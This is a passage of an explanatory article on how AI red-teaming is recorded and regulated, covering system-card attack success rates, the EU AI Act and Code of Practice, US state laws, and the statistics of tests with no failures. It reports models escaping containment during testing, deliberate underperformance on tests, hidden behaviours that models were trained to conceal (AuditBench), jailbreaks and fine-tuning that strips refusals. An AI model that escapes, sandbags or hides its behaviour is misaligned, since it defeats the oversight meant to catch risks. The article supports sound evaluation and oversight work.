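| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Adaptive attacks using malicious instructions in coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% success, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 | Whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Search for universal jailbreaks by four private organisations, with people and automated methods, for more than a month | OpenAI dealt with all of their findings before launch | Testers' hours, number of attempts, method of retesting |
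| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks | About half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol | Number of flags for each model, and how many were false alarms |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Automated safety tests during development, separate from red teaming | Increases and decreases in scores | The scores before the change |

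The Claude rate can be read in two very different ways if the phrase explaining how successes were counted is missing. If 0.41 per cent is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent and equally likely to work, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more secure. People who quote a headline figure from a card often leave out the counting rule, so a news story or blog can become a fifth record, with even less information than the card.

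Relative figures have a similar weakness. Half as many flags could mean 10 instead of 20 or 1,000 instead of 2,000.

Readers would learn more about GPT-5.6 from a list that gave the number of attempts and successes, the fix, and the result of retesting for each type of attack.

A single card may cover more than one version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so every figure needs to be labelled with the correct configuration. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected several charts that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

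Anthropic listed these corrections in a changelog at the front of the card. Stelling and colleagues recommend something similar for safety policies, because without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a quiet weakening. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page shows when the company published or last updated each card. A citation to a card should include the card's date as well as the model's name.

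### Why developers withhold details

Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as jailbreaks that still work and detailed accounts of how testers drew out a model's knowledge of viruses. Elicitation methods can also be valuable to competitors, since the same techniques may make a model perform better at ordinary work.

Once test questions are public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then do well by remembering the answers. Red teamers have the same problem with attacks they want to reuse. But Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example carries much less risk than publishing a whole benchmark. The Claude Opus 4 report, for instance, included results from 33 private questions about biological weapons. Publishing one of them, with the name of the pathogen removed, would have shown whether the test required careful planning or only the recall of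 facts.

Companies also have an interest in looking safe. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only the results of tests run with the model's safeguards on. They compare the risk of selective reporting with the case of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

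One of the ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that evaluators also leave out information about themselves because they are short of time or think the technical details are enough. Developers do sometimes publish results that reflect badly on them. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discussed how a model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show.

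Readers can judge whether a developer's stated reason for omitting a detail fits that detail, even though they can't see its motives. Neither danger nor trade secrecy is a good reason to omit the number of testers, the hours they worked, the model version they attacked or the number of attempts they made. A developer that publishes none of these probably either didn't think to include them or preferred not to.

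### Redacted versions and trusted reviewers

The usual way to protect sensitive details is to publish a redacted report and give the full one to someone trustworthy. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out such details if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the published report. Reed and colleagues counted a requirement as met when a developer had done this. For elicitation, they suggest that the third party confirm that the testers followed best practice.

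Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose dividing the material by subject. Their guide covers the risks of models that companies use internally, often before release. Evidence of misbehaviour by the models would mostly go into a public summary. Details of defences against dishonest employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing them would show those employees what they had to get around.

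Both approaches require readers to trust someone they can't check. A reviewer's statement gives little assurance if the developer chose the reviewer, paid for the work and decided which logs to hand over. Staufer and colleagues found these facts about integrity almost nowhere. The reviewer therefore needs to state what they saw, what they compared it with, and whether they asked for anything they didn't get. METR's statement about OpenAI's cuts to its report came close to providing these details.

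Redaction also works better when readers can see where the gaps are. A black bar or a note such as "two successful attacks omitted" tells them that something is missing and roughly how much, while a smoothly rewritten paragraph hides the cut. The shop could keep its successful request secret and still publish an entry like this:

> In three hours, one tester tried 40 ways to get a poem from the October 7 version. One worked, and 20 repeats of it produced 7 poems of at least four rhyming lines. After we changed the assistant's instructions, the same request failed all 20 times, but one of five reworded requests succeeded. We have withheld the wording. An outside reviewer, whom we paid a fixed fee, checked these figures against the complete log.

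## What the law requires developers to document

Most standards for reporting AI tests are voluntary, but some laws impose requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing and keep a record of it, which regulators can demand to see. California requires large developers to publish summaries of some of their tests, and New York will require the same from January 2027.

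### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act applies to providers, meaning companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. Providers must document all their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, but they have to red team only models with systemic risk. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread damage, for instance to public health, public security or fundamental rights.

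Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. It explains in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a modest model that works well as an agent could qualify.

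The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous the model is. A small model trained heavily on virology could be more worrying than a large one trained mostly to translate, yet its developer would have no duty to red team it unless the Commission intervened.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

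### The duty to test and the record of the tests

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The testing must aim to find and reduce systemic risks. A developer may therefore have to test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, but the article does not require it to test whether the model is rude to customers.

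Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Section 1 applies to general-purpose models at large and covers such things as the model's architecture, training methods, data and energy use. Section 2, which Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces along with the rest, adds three items for models with systemic risk:

- the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations
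- adversarial testing and model adaptations
- the system architecture, showing how the software components fit together

The second item requires developers to give, "where applicable", a "detailed description" of what they have set up "for the purpose of conducting" internal or external adversarial testing. After a comma, it adds "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", which can be read in two ways. If "conducting" applies to both testing and adaptations, developers must describe how they organised both. If it applies only to testing, they must describe the adaptations themselves, including what they changed.

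The second reading is more useful to a regulator, who would want to know that a model had learned to answer advanced biology questions, and not just which team trained it. The choice of reading matters less because Section 1 already requires the developer to explain its training techniques, main design choices and what it designed the model to optimise for. Neither section explicitly requires the developer to compare the model's behaviour before and after an adaptation.

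The sentence about adversarial testing also leaves out results, so a developer could read it as requiring only a description of the testers and their procedures. But Article 55 treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation, and the first item in Section 2 requires evaluation results. The Commission therefore has a good argument that developers must document the attack success rate and the rule for counting successes.

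"Where applicable" presumably excuses a developer from describing something it did not do. The phrase could apply to external testing, since the Annex refers to "internal and/or external" testing, and to adaptations, since a company might release a base model without training it further. It can't excuse a developer from red teaming a model with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires it.

The Act does not define "detailed description". One developer could write only that experts in biology and cybersecurity attacked its model for four weeks before release. Another could list the testers' hours, the version they attacked, the active safeguards, the number of attempts and the result of each retest. The wording of the Annex does not clearly rule out the first record, though only the second would let a regulator judge the testing.

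### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail. The European Commission describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not listed as signatories. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, but must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

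*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to fully assess each systemic risk before release and decide whether it is acceptable. They must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

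**Elicitation.** Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the attackers relevant to the risk would. They must also give the model tools and software similar to those it will have in use, and guard against it deliberately underperforming. The required strength of a test therefore depends on the threat model, but the developer decides which attackers are relevant.

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable qualifications include a doctorate, three years' relevant work or having designed a widely used test. Teams should have the access they need, which may include the model's internal activations and a helpful-only version. They also need enough computing power and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

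**External evaluators.** Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. But a signatory may go without them if it searched early and found no one suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model, with the same exception for similarly safe models. They must promise not to sue evaluators who act in good faith, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are more generous than those of some bounty programmes, which require indefinite secrecy.

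### The exemption for similarly safe models

To use this exemption, a signatory first needs a reference model. This is usually a model that has been through the full assessment, but one that was on the market before the Code was published can also qualify. The signatory must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm. Second, the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks. Third, the signatory knows of no other difference, for example in the model's architecture or safeguards, that would increase the risk.

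The exemption spares developers from repeating a month of outside testing for every minor update. Its weak point is its reliance on benchmarks, which can miss differences between models. On the easier version of SecureBio's virology test, for instance, OpenAI's o3 would have appeared no more capable in virology than o1, although the harder version showed a gap. The third condition offers some protection, but only against differences that the developer already knows about.

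### The model report

By the time they release a model, signatories must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Those acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if they send an interim report first.

The report describes the model, its versions and how the developer intends it to behave. It explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It also covers the test results, the safeguards, and the access and resources that internal and external testers had. For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the developer from picking its most flattering transcripts, but five samples would seldom include a failure that occurs once in a hundred attempts.

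External evaluators' reports go in as well, where confidentiality agreements allow. A signatory that used no external evaluators has to justify this.

If a developer deliberately changes a model so much that the reasoning in its report may no longer hold, it must update the report before releasing the change. New kinds of attack or a serious incident can also require an update. A signatory must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is about to replace the old one, or the model is similarly safe.

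The table separates what binds every developer of a model with systemic risk from what signatories have agreed to do.

| Subject | The Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Conduct and document it | Match the effort of relevant attackers |
| Testers | Internal, external or both | Qualified internal team and, with exceptions, independent outsiders |
| Testing time | Not specified | Adequate, with 20 business days as an example |
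| Record | Annex XI documentation, on request | Model report, by release or shortly after |
| Updates | Keep the documentation up to date | Before major changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Publication of test results | Not required | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

### When a company that modifies a model becomes responsible

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an original with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

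Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on its 3,000 customer chats, each about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^6 = 9 × 10^17 operations

The shop would need nearly four million times that amount to become a provider of a model with systemic risk. The shop may have other duties under the Act, such as telling customers that they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't have to produce Annex XI documentation.

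If a company's modification passes the threshold and the original model does not have systemic risk, the company has to document only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55, including adversarial testing.

The rule protects small businesses from paperwork meant for large laboratories, and the Commission accepted that few modifications would reach the threshold at first. But computing power is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a company could undo a model's safety training without having to document the change under these rules.

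The rule applies to other companies' models. When a developer trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as a later stage of the same model, so the developer remains responsible for documenting specialised versions such as GPT-Rosalind.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

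The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, which represents model providers, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests indicated that the Commission now expected companies to have their documentation ready.

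Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, described the questions to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and a company that still doesn't answer risks a fine.

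The AI Office is also working out who should count as an independent evaluator. At a workshop in July, it proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports both positive feedback and concerns, and presents the proposal as the Office's current view, which may change. Such scores could make it harder for a developer to satisfy the Code by hiring an evaluator likely to favour it.

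The Office has limited staff for this work. About 40 people work in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

### Models that escape during testing

The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in summer 2026 exposed a gap in the law. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of these tests describes planned trials of a system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape does not obviously fit that definition.

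Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Office would not enforce the rules during testing, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

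Scannell's reading fits the text of the exemption better, since an escape does not put a model on the market in any ordinary sense, but the official's is closer to the purpose of the Act, which requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. A court may have to decide. The dispute affects documentation mainly if the developer never releases the model. Once the developer releases it, Annex XI applies, and the documentation has to cover the red teaming done before release.

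Signatories of the Code have also accepted that they should assess and reduce risks during development. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office's questions about security included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

A panel of independent scientists then helped draft questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports no finding that either company broke the law.

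### What remains confidential

The public has no right under the Act to see a developer's Annex XI documentation. Developers keep it on file and hand it over if the AI Office or a national authority asks. Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. The only document about a model that every provider must publish is a summary of its training data, which need not mention red teaming.

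Signatories to the Code send the AI Office their model reports and the frameworks that set out how they manage systemic risks, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive details. Outsiders can therefore read a system card but can't check whether the report sent to the AI Office includes failures that the card omits.

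The AI Office may eventually ask for more openness from evaluators who work inside a company for long periods with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop invites proposals on what such evaluators should be free to publish and how long a developer could delay publication. The Commission also asks whether their reports should show what the developer removed and whether the cuts affect the conclusions.

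### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When these companies release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess these risks.

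SB 53 does not specifically require red teaming, set a minimum testing time or define how detailed a summary must be. Companies can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow. They must keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the requirements that developers publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

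## How much a test without failures proves

Even a complete record of a test does not settle how much the result proves. This matters most for a null result, in which testers observe no harmful behaviour. The model may be safe, or the test may have been too small or too weak to reveal the harmful behaviour.

### Zero failures in 520 prompts

Suppose testers send a model 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used public collection called AdvBench, and the model refuses them all. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes and that the prompts are independent, so a failure on one does not make a failure on another more likely. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, its chance of passing a test with n prompts is:

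(1 − p)^n

A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass this 520-prompt test 59.4 per cent of the time (0.999^520). It would give about 1,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests.

Testers can also work out which failure rates would make a clean result surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it has a chance of 5 per cent or less:

(1 − p)^520 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.0057

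The upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.57 per cent, or 1 failure in 174 prompts. A model with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Taking natural logarithms turns the first equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. For 520 prompts this gives 0.58 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a risk of 1 per cent.

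The usual formula for a margin of error is useless here, because it gives zero when there are no failures. A University of York teaching note uses the exact method instead, but it calculates a two-sided interval and so uses a chance of 2.5 per cent rather than 5. For 520 prompts, that raises the upper limit to 0.71 per cent. Both versions are legitimate, so a report has to specify which one it uses.

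The chance that the true rate is below 0.57 per cent depends partly on what the testers knew about the model beforehand, so the bound does not mean that this chance is 95 per cent. If the online shop took the bound as its best estimate and expected 57 leaks in every 10,000 conversations, it would probably expect far too many. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper bounds in further calculations out of caution can backfire. They recommend combining the test result with prior knowledge. Starting assumptions that supposedly contain no such knowledge can give different results. For this test, two standard ones give average estimates of 0.19 and 0.10 per cent.

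### Weighing a clean result

The confidence bound depends only on the number of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also considers how well a test distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. Let q1 be the chance that one run of a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q0 the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable model, which may still fail occasionally. If n independent runs find nothing, the likelihood ratio is:

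[(1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)]^n

The likelihood ratio is the probability that an unsafe model would pass the test divided by the probability that an acceptable model would pass. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. After a pass, the odds that the model is unsafe equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a red team would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. Someone who had thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should now put the chance that it is unsafe at 10 per cent.

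Another red team would also break 90 per cent of unsafe models, but it would break 85 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.67, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls only to 40 per cent. This team breaks nearly every model, so its failure is mostly a matter of luck. Even five failures by this team, with a combined ratio of 0.13, are slightly weaker evidence than one by the more discriminating team. Both teams have the same attack success rate against unsafe models, so that rate can't show which team's failure is stronger evidence.

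For a fixed set of prompts, each prompt counts as a run. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. The unsafe model is then 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to get through 520 prompts without a failure, and this ratio lowers a 50 per cent chance that the model is unsafe to about 44 per cent. About 4,400 prompts without a failure would provide as much evidence as one clean run by the more discriminating team. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them for any real team or test.

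How low the ratio should be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and that a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before testing. The ratio must then be 0.01 or less under Kaur's formula. Two clean runs by the more discriminating team would give a ratio of 0.012, just above that limit, and three would be enough.

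### Trying the test on models known to be unsafe

A test that finds no failures proves little unless the procedure has been shown to find them in a model that has them. Testers can learn q1 only by running their procedure on a reference model that they know to be unsafe, such as the variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

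Testers should also try the procedure on a model they consider acceptable, to estimate q0. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports both kinds of test. Three published models known to be misaligned gave misaligned answers 6.7, 17.5 and 29.2 per cent of the time, while the original model, before fine-tuning, gave none in 400. If answers are independent and q0 is close to zero, ten good answers from a new model reduce the odds that it resembles the worst of the three by a factor of about 32, but only halve the odds that it resembles the mildest.

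In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured detection on a much larger set of reference models. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to disclose it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about its behaviour each time. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the investigated model to continue, the figure was 58.0 per cent.

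The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. If a similar investigation of a new model found nothing, and such investigations never raised false alarms, the likelihood ratio would be 0.49 using the first success rate and 0.78 using the second. A developer that tried its methods only on easy reference models would therefore overestimate how much its null results prove.

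Tests can also produce false alarms. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the models' internal activations to make them more honest, the models often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agent wasted time following them up. In a real investigation, nobody would have known that the confessions were false.

A few trials on reference models give only a rough estimate of q1. If a team breaks an unsafe model in 9 of 10 independent runs, the exact 95 per cent interval for q1 is about 0.56 to nearly 1. If q1 is 0.56 and q0 is 0.1, one clean run only halves the odds that a new model is unsafe. The estimate of q1 will also be too high if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

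### Common harms and rare ones

The table shows how many independent prompts testers need to run without a failure at each of four rates of harm. The last three columns follow Kaur in comparing an unsafe model that fails at the given rate with an acceptable one that fails half as often.

| Failure rate of unsafe model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce its chance of passing to 5% | Prompts needed to halve the odds that a model is unsafe | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
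|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Testers need about ten times as many prompts to get equally strong evidence about a harm that is ten times rarer. A test of 520 prompts with no failures is good evidence about a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times. The result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nearly 14. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the same result changes the odds by less than 3 per cent.

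Kaur argues from this that critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless go too far, and that developers who cite them as evidence about rare catastrophes do too. Both points follow from the arithmetic, but how much a clean test proves depends on which failure rates are compared. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is hard to tell from one that fails once in 2,000, and somewhat easier to tell from one that never fails. Even when the comparison is with a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts is only 0.59.

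Kaur also finds that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true at a rate of 1 in 100, but both results favour the acceptable model, since an unsafe model would be expected to produce far more than one failure in 520. For rare harms, a failure is more informative. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a single failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the harm, which no number of clean results can rule out.

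If 100,000 independent prompts are the most that anyone can run, a test without failures can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence made hundreds of thousands of attempts, but most don't count toward this limit because they reused 7,826 requests and so were not independent.

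Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more prompts than setting an upper bound on either model's failure rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6 per cent.

### Related prompts

Real collections of prompts often contain many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the tenth version adds less information than the first. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

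design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

| Prompts per group (m) | Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Effective size of a 520-prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0 | 1 | 520 |
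| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 274 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 153 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 52 |

In the last row, each group counts as one observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for questions about the same passage of text.

The effective sample size is only a rough guide. Kaur warns against putting it into the formula for an exact bound and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups. For 52 groups of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1, this model gives an upper bound of about 0.8 per cent. The bound would be 0.57 per cent if the prompts were independent, and 1.1 per cent if the rule of three were applied to the effective sample size of 274.

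Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, because every result is the same. They have to take it from a reference model or an earlier test, or assume a cautious value. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that standard confidence intervals can fail on small tests with grouped questions, and proposes a Bayesian model that gives each group its own rate.

Answers to a repeated question also form groups. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values, says that treating such answers as independent is pseudoreplication, a well-known statistical error. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits of each model, with 16 scenarios run 20 times each. If all 320 were independent and had no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.9 per cent. If runs of the same scenario always gave the same result, there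 would be only 16 independent observations and the bound would be 17 per cent. The correct bound is probably between the two, but one of the report's failure rates comes entirely from a single scenario.

The Beam rates are also based on fewer than 320 audits whenever the judge rejects some, for instance because the model seemed to have detected the test or never reached the point of decision. Dropping such audits is reasonable, but readers need to know how many remain.

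Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is an early example of an ambiguous denominator. As Kaur recounts, the card reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in 4 cases out of 328 prompts. That is 1.2 per cent of prompts, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not report how many of those were harmful.

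If the other 324 prompts produced no harmful responses, the total was between 4 and 20, or 0.24 to 1.2 per cent of responses. A customer receives one response at a time, so the rate per response would be more useful for predicting what customers will see. The card noted that one of the four prompts produced harmful responses about half the time, which shows that responses to the same prompt were not independent. Still, it gave an exact count and the exact number of prompts, which is more than most developers' reports do.

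### Prompts unlike real use

A confidence bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Suppose the shop's assistant never reveals the discount code in 520 English conversations but always reveals it when asked in Welsh. The bound of 0.57 per cent would be correct for English conversations but would not apply to Welsh ones. Testing more English prompts would lower the bound, but it would still apply only to English.

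Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real messages. Another measure gave almost the same result. But the real messages came mostly from ordinary users, and a benchmark of harmful requests should differ from ordinary conversation. To find out whether the prompts resemble real attacks, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

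*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording matters by having a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The paper estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia in about one in a million tries, but in 19 per cent of tries for one rewording with the same meaning. A test containing only the original wording would almost certainly have found no harmful answer.

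*Claude 2*, Anthropic's post announcing the model, described the test set as "a large representative set of harmful prompts". Readers can use such a claim only if they know what the prompts represent, such as customers' usual requests or determined attacks.

### Attempts that build on one another

When a skilled red teamer sends 100 messages and adjusts each based on the last, the messages are not independent trials. If the tester starts with a wrong idea of how the safeguards work, all 100 may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires someone, preferably a different person, to start again without the first tester's notes.

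The difference can be large. Suppose the shop hires a tester for an afternoon and gets a clean result after 100 messages. If it treats each message as an independent trial, with a 5 per cent chance of breaking an unsafe assistant and no chance of breaking a sound one, the likelihood ratio is 0.006. But if trials on a leaky version of the assistant show that testers like this one succeed in half of their afternoons, the ratio is 0.5, and the evidence is about 80 times weaker than the shop thought.

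An adaptive campaign counted as a single test can still be worth thousands of fixed benchmark prompts if the team running it is good at telling unsafe models from safe ones. To establish that value, evaluators have to measure how often the team succeeds against unsafe models. The number of messages the team sends is no substitute for this success rate.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

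The sample sizes in Kaur's table apply to tests that record only whether each prompt succeeded. Testers can learn more from a prompt by measuring how close it came to succeeding. If a request for the discount code works once in 1,000 tries, a single try will almost certainly fail, but testers who repeat the request can find that it is more dangerous than one that works once in a million tries.

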